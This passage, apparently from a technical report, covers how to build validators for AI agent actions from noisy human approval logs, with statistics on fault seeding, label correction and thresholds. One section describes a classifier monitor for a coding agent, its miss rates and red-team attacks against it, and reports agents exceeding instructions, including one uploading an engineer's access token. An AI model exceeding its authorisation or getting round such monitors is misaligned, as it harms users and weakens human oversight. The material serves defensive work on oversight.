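People can also disagree about what counts as finding a fault. Pereira and colleagues had three experienced developers label the same 60 review comments, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. A written description of each planted fault, with examples of what counts as finding it, should reduce this disagreement.

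### Whether seeded faults are too artificial

A validator that catches planted faults may still miss natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on 42 circuit designs. Each had a natural fault, left by the language model that wrote the code, and a planted one, made by a single automatic edit such as swapping an operator. Twelve models reviewed the designs, missing natural faults in 28 of 504 cases and planted ones in 9 of 504. They missed natural faults about three times as often, a difference that is easy to overlook in the catch rates of 94% and 98%. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is a single visible change, while faulty generated code looks right as a whole.

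*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap for software. The best model had an F-measure of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the changes containing planted bugs had a median length of five lines, compared with 117 for those containing real bugs. The labels for the real bugs also came from a program that counted every passage a bug fix removed or altered as a bug, although such fixes often include unrelated tidying. The gap may therefore have more to do with the size of the changes and poor labels than with whether the bugs were planted.

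Software testers plant faults in code to check how good their automated tests are, and they have argued for years about how well these faults represent real ones. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites two studies of real faults. More than 50% of the faults in one study and more than 70% in the other involved more than two places in the code, so a single edit could not reproduce them. One of those studies also found that 73% of real faults were coupled to simple planted ones, which means roughly that tests that expose the planted faults also expose the real ones.

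Planted faults can also be too hard. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes earlier research in which hand-planted faults made tests look worse than they were, while carefully chosen automatic edits gave a good indication of the tests' quality. Someone asked to plant a fault may try to hide it. Removing easy faults can also make the set too hard. Ebadian and colleagues dropped pairs that a panel of models had already solved, so the scores they report are lower than they would be on all the flaws they planted.

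The mix of fault types in a test can make the measured catch rate too high or too low, even if every fault is realistic. Suppose a validator catches 90% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 55%, but if 80% of natural faults are subtle, the real rate is 34%. A team can estimate the real rate by measuring the catch rate for each type and using re-review to estimate the natural mix.

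The best check is to run the validator on both planted and natural faults. If it catches 320 of 385 planted faults (83%) and 26 of 44 natural faults found in re-review (59%), the gap is 24 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 39. That gap would mean the planted faults are too easy, at least compared with those that reviewers missed. The team should then estimate the catch rate from the natural faults and plant more faults like the 18 that the validator missed. The planted set is still useful for comparing two versions of the validator, because it is large enough to show smaller differences.

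## Getting better labels, or doing without them

Once a team has re-reviewed a sample of its approvals, it can keep the approvals as training labels, correct them or leave them out. The best reason to keep them is that they contain local knowledge, such as which files the team guards closely and which outside services its agents may contact. Approvals also let a system adapt quickly to change. Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from its developer's decisions, adjusts after a handful of approvals, whereas experts would need time to label new examples.

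Rejections are usually worth keeping. In the example log, 68 of the 87 rejected items are faulty, so a rejection raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 78%, whereas an approval hardly changes it. If reviewers are equally likely to miss any fault, a validator trained on even these labels can rank items correctly, and the team may only need to lower its rejection threshold.

A catch rate close to the false alarm rate removes this advantage. If the reviewers had caught 1% of the faults, the log would contain five rejected faulty items and 19 rejected sound ones, so most rejections would train the classifier to reject sound work. A type of fault that reviewers never catch is just as serious, and a good overall catch rate can hide it. Suppose 8 of the 22 faults found in a re-review of 500 approvals are missing checks, and none of the 87 rejections involves one. The log then contains about 160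 missing checks that reviewers approved, and a classifier trained on it will learn that removing a check is normal. The labels may still be usable for other faults, but the team needs another way to catch missing checks.

### Re-reviewing selected approvals

The most direct fix is to re-review approved items and correct their labels. This works only if the new reviewers can recognise what the first reviewers missed. It is also slow, so the engineer has to choose which approvals to send back. One option is to train a classifier on the uncorrected log and re-review the approvals it scores highest.

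Suppose again that half of the 500 faults are obvious and half are subtle, and that reviewers caught 27% of the obvious ones and almost none of the subtle ones. If the classifier recognises every obvious fault and the re-reviewers make no mistakes, 500 re-reviews would produce the following.

| Approvals re-reviewed | Obvious faults found | Subtle faults found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 with the highest scores | 183 | 8 | 191 |
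| 500 at random | 9 | 13 | 22 |

Selecting items by score finds almost nine times as many faults but fewer subtle ones, because the scores reflect what reviewers already tended to catch. After these corrections, nearly all the obvious faults would be labelled correctly, but 97% of the subtle ones would still be labelled sound. It is therefore better to split the budget between high-scoring items, a random sample and items where a fault would do serious damage, such as changes to payment code.

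Re-reviewers may also work faster if given a specific suspicion to check. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) check mathematical proofs in two steps. A language model first proposes possible errors, and a second copy of it decides whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. On research-level problems, the model's AUC was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors, although the reference labels for the single errors came from another language model. A person would probably also find it easier to decide whether a change removes the double-charge check than to search the whole change for faults, but might overlook faults the model had not proposed.

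Nie and colleagues also measured how much it helps to check training labels. They trained the second copy on proposed errors, each labeled as serious or not. Any error proposed in a valid proof is labeled "not serious". Labeling every error proposed in an invalid proof as serious is simple but makes some labels wrong, because some of these errors are minor or imaginary. They therefore had the untrained model judge each of these errors five times, with access to the reference answer. They kept an error in the training set if it was judged serious at least three times and discarded it otherwise. The table compares training with and without this check, at a threshold that rejects at most 5% of valid proofs.

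| Proofs | Invalid proofs in the set | Caught without the check | Caught with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 58 | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 163 | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 | 60.0% | 62.3% |

These gains amount to about three extra proofs in the first set and one in each of the others, so they are weak evidence of the size of the benefit. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same proofs. The labels were for proposed errors, not past approvals, and a model with reference answers checked them. Code changes rarely have reference answers, and the closest substitutes are test results and incident reports.

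The same study also found mistakes in careful human approvals. Mathematicians had labelled the 200 Hard2Verify proofs step by step and accepted 42. Nie and colleagues re-examined all 200 and reclassified five of the 42 as invalid, with confirmation from a human expert. Four of the five contained a false step, and one left out a necessary part of the argument. They did not reclassify any rejected proof as valid.

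The wording of the question affects the new labels too. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people label the same items differently depending on whether they answer a factual question or judge whether something breaks a rule. In one task, some participants noted whether a dog in a photo looked aggressive, while others read an apartment building's rule against aggressive dogs and decided whether the dog broke it (Zewe, *Study*, MIT News). The factual answers implied more violations in all four data sets, with gaps of 8% to 20%, and a model trained on the factual answers reported violations too readily.

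Asking re-reviewers "Does this change remove a check?" may therefore produce a stricter validator than asking them "Should we reject this change?" The re-review form should use the question that the validator will have to answer. Balagopalan and colleagues had not yet tested expert labellers, who may differ less.

Tidying up the old records takes less work than examining the items again, but it can't correct a wrong approval. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2025) started with 176,613 code review comments and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones and rewrite the rest more clearly. A model trained on the new comments scored 46% higher on BLEU, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference. However, the rewriting preserved each reviewer's meaning, so it could not point out a fault the reviewer had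 missed.

### Weighting approvals by signs of scrutiny

An engineer can also leave the labels as they are and give more weight in training to approvals that look careful. Signs of care in the log include the time per decision, the comments and the position in the session. Weighting helps only if these signs correlate with the catch rate, and if the catch rate is high among the decisions that look most careful.

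In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught about 17% of the faults early in a session and about 5% late in one. With the example log's fault prevalence and false alarm rate, those catch rates would affect the approvals as follows.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Share of approvals that are faulty |
|---|---|
| 5% (late in a session) | 4.8% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 4.2% |
| 80% | 1.0% |

Discarding every late approval would hardly improve the labels. Early reviewers are more than three times as likely to catch a fault, but they still miss most faults, so their approvals are nearly as unreliable. Weighting becomes worthwhile when some reviewers catch closer to 80% of faults.

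Discarding quick approvals can also introduce a new bias, because short changes often get quick approvals simply for being simple. If the engineer discards these approvals but keeps all rejections, the training set loses many short, sound changes, and the validator learns to associate short changes with rejection. Comparing approvals only with others of the same type and size reduces this problem. A safer method is to re-review a sample of the quick approvals and a sample of the slow ones, then base the weights on the catch rate in each group. A team that can't do this should probably remove only the approvals that nobody considered, such as those from a standing permission.

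### Treating approvals as unlabelled

*Positive-unlabelled learning* keeps the rejections as examples of faults but no longer treats approvals as evidence that an item is sound. The classifier learns from known positives, here the rejected items, and unlabelled items, here the approved ones, which may be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compares this to medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a patient whose record doesn't list it may still have it.

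Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived a simple correction that relies on two assumptions. Reviewers must never reject a sound item, so that the false alarm rate f is zero, and they must be equally likely to catch every fault, so that the noise is uniform. The learned score, f + (c − f)·η(x), then becomes c·η(x), which gives

η(x) = score / c

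The engineer trains an ordinary classifier to predict rejections and divides its scores by the reviewers' catch rate c. To reject items that are more likely faulty than not, the engineer sets the threshold on the original score at c/2, which is 0.068 for the example log.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's scores over held-out rejected items. They tested this on artificial data, labelling a random 20% of the positives. With only 20 labelled examples to average, the estimate was 19.3%, and the corrected classifier was close to one trained on complete labels. But they had constructed the data to satisfy both assumptions.

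In the example log, 19 of the 87 rejected items are sound, so the false alarm rate is not zero. Suppose that every item in the log is recognisably faulty or recognisably sound. The 68 faulty items among the rejections then score 0.136 each and the 19 sound ones 0.002, so the average score is 0.107, well below the true catch rate. The table shows the fault probabilities that result from three corrections.

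| | Learned score | Score / 0.136 (true catch rate) | Score / 0.107 (estimate from the log) | (Score − 0.002) / 0.134 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly faulty item | 0.136 | 100% | 127% | 100% |
| Item with an even chance of a fault | 0.069 | 51% | 65% | 50% |
| Certainly sound item | 0.002 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Average over the log (fault prevalence) | 0.0087 | 6.4% | 8.2% | 5.0% |

Dividing by the true catch rate is nearly right for any single item, but the extra 1.5% adds up to about 140 nonexistent faults across 9,500 sound items. Dividing by the catch rate estimated from the log is worse, because some probabilities exceed 100% and the estimated prevalence is 8.2% instead of 5%.

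The last column is correct because it subtracts the false alarm rate before dividing. In *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, Jain, White and Radivojac (2016) derive this kind of correction for cases where some labelled positives are wrong. They also prove that the data alone do not generally determine the required rates, so one has to assume, roughly, that neither class is a mixture containing the other. A re-review measures the catch rate and false alarm rate directly, so it does not need this assumption.

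The averaging shortcut also fails when faulty and sound items look alike, even if reviewers never reject a sound item. Suppose the classifier cannot tell 1,000 items apart, and half of them are faulty. It gives them all a score of 0.068, so the rejected ones also average 0.068. Dividing the score by this average gives every item a fault probability of 100%, twice the true value.

Bekker and Davis note that such data cannot show whether positives are rare or just rarely labelled. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), the usual assumptions for resolving this all attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low labelling rate, which here means a low catch rate.

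No single divisor can correct the scores if reviewers miss some faults more often than others, and this is a bigger problem than the 19 mistaken rejections. If half the faults are obvious and half subtle, an obvious fault scores 0.27, and dividing by 0.136 gives a probability of 199%. A subtle fault scores 0.002 and gets 1.5%, the same as a sound item.

If the team knows the catch rate for each recognisable group of items, it can divide by the group's own rate instead. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the faults in newcomers' changes but only 5% of those in maintainers'. Ignoring false alarms, a change that is certain to be faulty then gets a fault probability of 100% in both groups. This doesn't help with subtle faults that reviewers reject no more often than sound items, because the divisor, c − f, is then zero.

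*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that current methods for uneven labelling either have to estimate such item-specific rates or make overly restrictive assumptions. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) covers how to test for uniform labelling, but it also assumes that negative items are never labelled, and some in the example log are.

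### Estimating reviewers' error rates from overlapping decisions

If several reviewers decide on the same items, their disagreements can be used to estimate how often each of them is wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to do this for patient records whose true answers nobody knows. The method starts with a guess about which items are faulty, such as those that most reviewers rejected. Assuming the guess is right, it estimates each reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate, then uses these rates to update the probability that each item is faulty. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Ordinary logs often have only one decision per item, so a team would have to have, say, three people review the same items without seeing each other's decisions.

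Dawid and Skene's method can do much better than a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers make errors independently and have the same catch rate and false alarm rate as the reviewers in the example log. A majority vote would catch only 5% of the faults. But false alarms are so rare that an item with exactly one rejection has a 73% chance of being faulty. The method can estimate this probability and label such items faulty, which raises the share of faults caught to 36%. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation in which annotators made errors independently and missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three annotators per item, the method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote.

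*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states the key assumption that responses are independent once the true label is known. Among sound items, or among faulty ones, one reviewer's decision must not help predict another's. Reviewers who miss the same faults violate this assumption. In an extreme case, three reviewers follow the same checklist, all reject the same 68 faulty items and approve everything else. Because they agree perfectly, the method estimates that there were only 68 faults and that each reviewer caught 100% of them, although the true catch rate is 13.6%.

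Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose each of the three reviewers catches 27% of the obvious faults and rejects subtle faults at the same 0.2% rate as sound items. Their decisions would look exactly like those from a log with 250 equally easy faults. The method would therefore give a catch rate of 27%, twice the true rate, and count the 250 subtle faults as sound. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

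Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare several imperfect tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that severe infections are often easier for every test to detect, so the tests tend to miss the same mild cases. In their simulations, models that wrongly assumed the tests' errors were independent gave biased estimates of accuracy. They recommend allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that general positive correlation between tests would make them all look more accurate than they are, though it found no convincing evidence of such correlation among its own methods.

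Replacing the human reviewers with several language models does not ensure independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better of two responses and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. They estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

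which gives about 3.5 for these ten. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, at about 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to a panel of models. On one data set it was right 70.7% of the time, below the 72.0% of a majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on another.

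Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes. With human reviewers, the items to check are those that everyone approved. In the example with obvious and subtle faults, Dawid and Skene's method would predict about five faults in a random sample of 500 of these items, but a careful re-review would find about 18. A gap this large shows that the reviewers are missing the same kind of fault.

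*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that scarce trusted labels are usually better used to calibrate every judge than to pick out the most accurate ones. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) accounts for the dependence between judges when combining their labels. Such models can correct for partly shared errors, but they can't find faults that every reviewer treats like sound work, because the reviewers' decisions don't distinguish the two.

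### Judging by written criteria

Instead of training a validator on past decisions, a team can write down what warrants rejection and have a general language model apply those criteria to each item. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, while human testers refused 13.6%.

In the design described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files within the project need no approval. Most other actions go to the classifier, which in that version is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long written prompt. The fixed part of the prompt explains how to work out what a command would really do and what the user has authorised. For example, the question "can we fix this?" does not authorise anything. Users can edit three other parts, which list the systems to trust, the actions to block and the exceptions to allow. The default block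 list has more than 20 rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and sending data to a service the user never mentioned.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it favours blocking an action, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

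Anthropic tuned the classifier on examples from internal model testing in which agents exceeded their instructions or made honest mistakes. It also keeps a log of incidents, including one in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Its account mentions no training on users' approvals, which would have been a poor source of labels because users approve nearly every prompt.

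Human decisions did contribute to the test set, which contains 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. These came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The full classifier missed 17% of them, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary internal use. With 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. The test may also understate the true rate, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions and the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

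In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A validator that was never trained on approvals can therefore still give them too much weight if they appear in its input.

Written criteria are easier to correct than a set of labels. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

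Written criteria cover only what someone thought to include, and the model may apply them badly. A criteria-based validator therefore must be tested on known faults, just as a trained one must. It also starts without local knowledge. For example, auto mode by default trusts only the repository the user is working in, so users have to add their organisation's other systems themselves.

Past rejections can supply some of this knowledge without serving as training labels. An engineer could read the reasons given for the 87 rejections in the example log and turn the sound reasons into rules. The re-review should come first, because otherwise the reasons for the reviewers' 19 mistaken rejections could become rules too.

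## Training for rare faults and setting the threshold

Even after a team corrects some labels, its log will usually contain far more approvals than rejections. The usual remedies for class imbalance make the rejections count for more in training. They can stop a classifier from approving everything, but they can't teach it to catch a kind of fault that reviewers always approved, because they rely on the labels already in the log.

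### Reweighting, oversampling, focal loss and logit adjustment

*Reweighting* multiplies the penalty on every rejected item by a weight w. If reviewers rejected a share q of the items that look like x, the average log loss on those items becomes −wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q)

The weight therefore multiplies the odds of rejection by w. In the example log, a weight of 114 gives the 87 rejections the same total influence as the 9,913 approvals. Suppose again that reviewers catch 27% of obvious faults and reject items with subtle faults no more often than sound items.

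| Item | Score after ordinary training | Score with rejections weighted 114 times |
|---|---|---|
| Certain obvious fault | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Certain subtle fault | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| Certainly sound | 0.002 | 0.19 |

At a threshold of one half, the reweighted validator rejects the obvious faults, while the ordinary one rejects nothing. But the ordinary validator would make the same decisions as the reweighted one if its threshold were lowered to 0.0087. Subtle faults and sound items still have identical scores after reweighting.

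Reweighting also increases the effect of mistaken rejections, as Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels*. The 19 sound items that reviewers rejected carry 0.2% of the total weight in ordinary training and 11% after reweighting.

*Oversampling* adds more examples of the rare class. Copying each rejection 114 times has the same effect as a weight of 114. SMOTE, the best-known variant, creates new examples instead. It picks a rare example x₁ and one of its five nearest rare neighbours x₂, then places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

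x_new = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁), with λ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

SMOTE places every new example between items that reviewers rejected. If it paired the 87 rejections in the example log at random, 39% of the pairs would include at least one sound item. Hardly any would include a subtle fault, because reviewers caught almost none.

*Focal loss* reduces the influence of items that the model already gets right. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is now the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and γ is often 2. With γ = 2, an approval that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps a ten-thousandth of its usual penalty. This reduces the emphasis on thousands of easy approvals, but it is risky when labels are wrong. If the model is 80% sure that a change deserves rejection but the recorded label is "approved", the item keeps 64% of its penalty. Training therefore concentrates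 on careless approvals of recognisable faults as well as on rare rejections.

*Logit adjustment* changes the logit, the model's raw score before conversion to a probability. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to derive the correction, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. In the example log, this raises the log odds of rejection by log 114, or 4.74, for every item. A team can apply the shift after training or build it into the loss, and *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) gives formulas for both. For a well-fitted model, the result is the same as giving rejections a weight of 114.

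Reweighting, focal loss and logit adjustment each apply a fixed rule to q, the probability that reviewers reject an item, so a flexible model gives any two items with the same q the same score. If reviewers approved every change that removed a payment check, q is zero for those changes, and none of these methods can separate them from sound changes that reviewers also always approved.

Rebalancing may still help a model learn the faults that appear among the rejections, but the evidence is mixed. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that new variants beat SMOTE in 79% of the decided comparisons in the papers that introduced them. In independent studies, the gains shrank when researchers used strong classifiers and tuned the threshold. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole data set before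 splitting it, so items created from test examples end up in the training set and inflate the results.

In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained clinical risk models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients. They tried copying rare cases, discarding common ones and SMOTE. Each method changed the AUC by 0.01 or less, and none improved it overall. All three damaged *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports better results for SMOTE on five public data sets. SMOTE harmed calibration only slightly, and the improvement in discrimination usually outweighed that harm. Discarding common cases did much more damage, raising the average calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most imbalanced data set. Recalibrating the scores afterwards repaired much of the damage.

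It makes sense for most teams to start with ordinary training and a lower threshold, then keep a rebalancing method only if it catches more faults in the clean test at the same false alarm rate.

### Synthetic faults for an emergency-braking classifier

Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events*, had to deal with both imbalance and one-sided label errors. They work for the carmaker Li Auto, whose cars brake automatically when a collision seems imminent. Most of these braking events are justified and on time, but the engineers need to find those where the car braked too late ("delayed triggers") or for no reason ("false triggers"). Staff had labelled about 100,000 events by hand. Correct triggers outnumbered delayed triggers by roughly 50 to 1, and false triggers by the same ratio.

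Hao and colleagues consider the labels of delayed and false triggers nearly perfect, because experts analyse those events closely. About 1% of the events labelled correct were really delayed or false. At a ratio of 50:1:1 (correct, delayed, false), 100,000 events include about 96,150 labelled correct and 3,850 labelled as faults. One percent of 96,150 is about 960 hidden faults, so about a fifth of all 4,810 faults are labelled correct.

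The annotators therefore caught about 80% of the faults, compared with 13.6% in the example log. An 80% catch rate is high enough for a classifier to outperform the annotators, so the study is good evidence about rare faults when labels are moderately careful, but not when reviewers missed most faults.

The table gives the precision of each method when it finds 90% of the labelled faults of that type. All the methods used the same underlying neural network.

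| Method | Delayed triggers | False triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.2% | 45.7% |
| Focal loss | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| SMOTE | 45.9% | 44.1% |
| Ensemble (average of several models) | 49.8% | 48.6% |
| Ensemble with synthetic faults | 56.5% | 55.3% |
| The same, with suspect majority labels removed | 60.1% | 59.7% |

Focal loss and SMOTE gained about two points on delayed triggers and lost a little on false triggers. These differences could easily be due to chance, since the test set has only about 190 faults of each type. To find 173 of 192 delayed triggers, the base model would raise about 219 false alarms, while the full method would raise only about 115. A different ensemble, which discards most of the majority class, did worst, with 33.8%.

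The largest gain over the plain ensemble came from synthetic faults, which Hao and colleagues made in three ways. They edited correct triggers, for example by moving the obstacle closer so that the car stopped too late, or deleting it so that the car braked for nothing. They copied the movements of the car and the obstacle from a real fault into another scene. They also hid random bystanders in real faults. An automatic check discarded scenes in which the obstacle overlapped another road user. Adding one synthetic fault per real one worked better than adding half as many or twice as many.

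Unlike reweighting, inserting known faults adds information to the training set, because the person who designs the edit knows that it creates a fault. An engineer could delete the payment check from many different changes and label the altered versions "rejected". Those labels would be right even if the original reviewers had never caught a missing check. The unaltered versions should also stay in the training set, after a careful re-review, so that the classifier learns from the missing check and not from some other feature of the chosen changes. Neither version should appear in the clean test.

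The method covers only faults that someone can describe and imitate. Hao and colleagues could not simulate delays that occur when the car's tracking system loses an obstacle and then registers it as a new one. They also warn that their edits don't change how other road users react, so the scenes are not fully realistic.

The test set probably contains labelling errors too. Hao and colleagues split the annotated events into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and don't describe relabelling the test events, so about 96 of the test events labelled correct are probably faults. Suppose half of these are delayed triggers. If the final model flags 90% of those, its real precision on delayed triggers is about 75%, not the reported 60.1%. If it flags none of them, its precision is as reported, but it finds only 72% of all delayed triggers instead of 90%. The test would therefore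 underrate a model that learned to detect faults the annotators missed.

### Automatic removal of suspect labels

The last row of the table reflects a cleaning step that needs no human review. Hao and colleagues first trained a model on all the data and recorded the *hardness* of each "correct trigger" label, which is one minus the probability the model gives that label. Borderline events tend to start hard and become easier during training, while mislabelled ones tend to stay hard. But a model can eventually memorise a wrong label, so they used a running average of hardness over the whole of training. In a check with 50 borderline events and 50 deliberately mislabelled ones, averaging reduced the overlap between the two groups from 0.305 to 0.050.

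They set the hardness cut-off using *probes*, which were known delayed and false triggers deliberately relabelled as correct. They measured how hard the probes were for the model, set the cut-off at the probes' mean hardness plus one standard deviation, and discarded any event labelled correct that exceeded it. This removed about 0.75% of the majority class and raised precision by 3.6 points for delayed triggers and 4.4 points for false ones.

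It is unclear how many of the discarded labels were wrong. If hardness followed a normal distribution, only 16% of the probes would exceed this cut-off. With 1% of the majority mislabelled, the method would then be expected to remove about 0.16% of the majority as genuine errors, but it removed 0.75%. The distribution may well be skewed, but the method may also have discarded many difficult events with correct labels. In either case, precision improved, at least when measured against the annotators' labels.

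Similar methods can do harm when they are free to discard rare examples. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested Co-teaching, which trains two networks and has each choose the lowest-loss examples for the other to train on. On images of seven kinds of skin lesion, with 20% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare kinds early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. Rare examples are hard to learn at first, so their losses looked like those of mislabelled ones. With 50% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training (65.7% against 55.4%) but did worse on most kinds of lesion other than the most common one.

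Hao and colleagues avoided this by keeping every recorded fault and removing only majority labels. That precaution is essential for an approval log. In the example log with uniform noise, a well-fitted model gives a certain fault a rejection score of 0.136. The label's hardness is then 0.864 if reviewers rejected the fault and 0.136 if they approved it. A cleaning program that could discard either label would discard the correct rejection and keep the wrong approval.

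Even with this precaution, the method can't find faults that reviewers always approved. The model agrees with those approvals, so these faults score as low on hardness as sound items do. Probes made from past rejections don't help, because they resemble the faults that reviewers already catch. They also use up rejections, which is a problem when there are only 68 known faults rather than thousands. With so few, it is better to send the hardest approvals to re-review than to delete them.

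### Setting the threshold from costs

A threshold of one half treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally costly. Suppose that a missed fault costs M, a false alarm costs F, and an item has a probability p of being faulty. Approving it has an expected cost of pM and rejecting it one of (1 − p)F. Rejection is cheaper when

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the validator should reject any item whose fault probability exceeds 1/51, or 1.96%. Scores learned from the example log estimate the chance that reviewers would reject an item, so this threshold has to be converted. By the formula for learned scores, a fault probability of 1.96% corresponds to a score of 0.002 + 0.134 × 0.0196 = 0.0046, so the right threshold is about 0.46%, not 50%. If the engineer had weighted each rejection 114 times as heavily as an approval, the equivalent threshold would be about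 35%, so a threshold carried over from one training method to another can be badly wrong.

A threshold this low is unreliable. Sound items score 0.2%, so among 1,000 similar items reviewers would reject about two if all were sound and about five if 1.96% were faulty. Chance can easily hide that difference, and there are only 87 rejections to estimate it from. The conversion also assumes uniform noise. In the example with obvious and subtle faults, the 0.46% threshold rejects items with a 1% chance of an obvious fault but approves items that are certain to have a subtle one.

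If a human reviewer makes the final decision on rejected items, the threshold also depends on how many faults the reviewer catches. Suppose missing a fault is 50 times as bad as spending time on one check, and the reviewer catches a share r of the faults. A check is then worthwhile when the probability of a fault, p, exceeds 1/(50r). That threshold is 2.2% for a reviewer who catches 90% of faults and 14.7% for one who catches 13.6%, so sending more items to careless reviewers mostly wastes their time.

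### Setting it from a false alarm limit

Many teams would struggle to estimate the harm from a missed fault but know how many false alarms they can handle. They can set a limit on one kind of error, here false alarms, and minimise the other, an approach statisticians call *Neyman–Pearson classification*.

Suppose the limit is a false alarm rate of 2%. The engineer scores 1,000 randomly chosen items that careful re-review has found to be sound, and sets the threshold so that 20 of them score above it. Because of sampling error, the true rate will exceed 2% about half the time. To be 95% confident of staying within the limit, the engineer should let only 12 of the 1,000 score above the threshold. This method works with any score, calibrated or not. The team should then measure the catch rate and false alarm rate it reports on a separate set of reliably labelled items, including known faults.

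Using past approvals in place of clean items would make the validator too lenient. The 9,913 approvals in the example log include 432 faults, and a good classifier scores those highest. A limit of 2% allows it to reject only 198 approved items, so it would miss at least 234 of the 432 faults even if it raised no false alarms. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, cite earlier work that found the same effect. They also show that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine the error rates needed to correct it. Their solution makes assumptions about how the classes differ and assumes that labelling errors depend only on an item's true class. Approval logs probably violate the second assumption.

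A lower threshold catches more faults but takes more reviewer time. The next table extends the earlier example of a detector that catches 90% of faults with a 2% false alarm rate. It varies the threshold while keeping the detector's discrimination (d′) fixed, for 10,000 items with 500 faults. Each rejected item takes 15 minutes to check, and the total penalty counts 1 for each false alarm and 50 for each miss.

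| False alarm rate | Faults caught | Sound items rejected | Hours of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 388 | 48 | 109 | 5,648 |
| 2% | 450 | 190 | 160 | 2,690 |
| 5% | 477 | 475 | 238 | 1,625 |
| 10% | 490 | 950 | 360 | 1,450 |
| 20% | 497 | 1,900 | 599 | 2,050 |

Raising the false alarm rate from 2% to 5% catches 27 more faults and takes 78 more hours of checking. Raising it from 10% to 20% catches seven more and takes another 239 hours, which isn't worth it at these costs. The total cost is lowest at a rate of about 8%, but a team with only 160 hours available has to stop at 2%. If the team checks faster to cover more alarms, perfunctory review could return.

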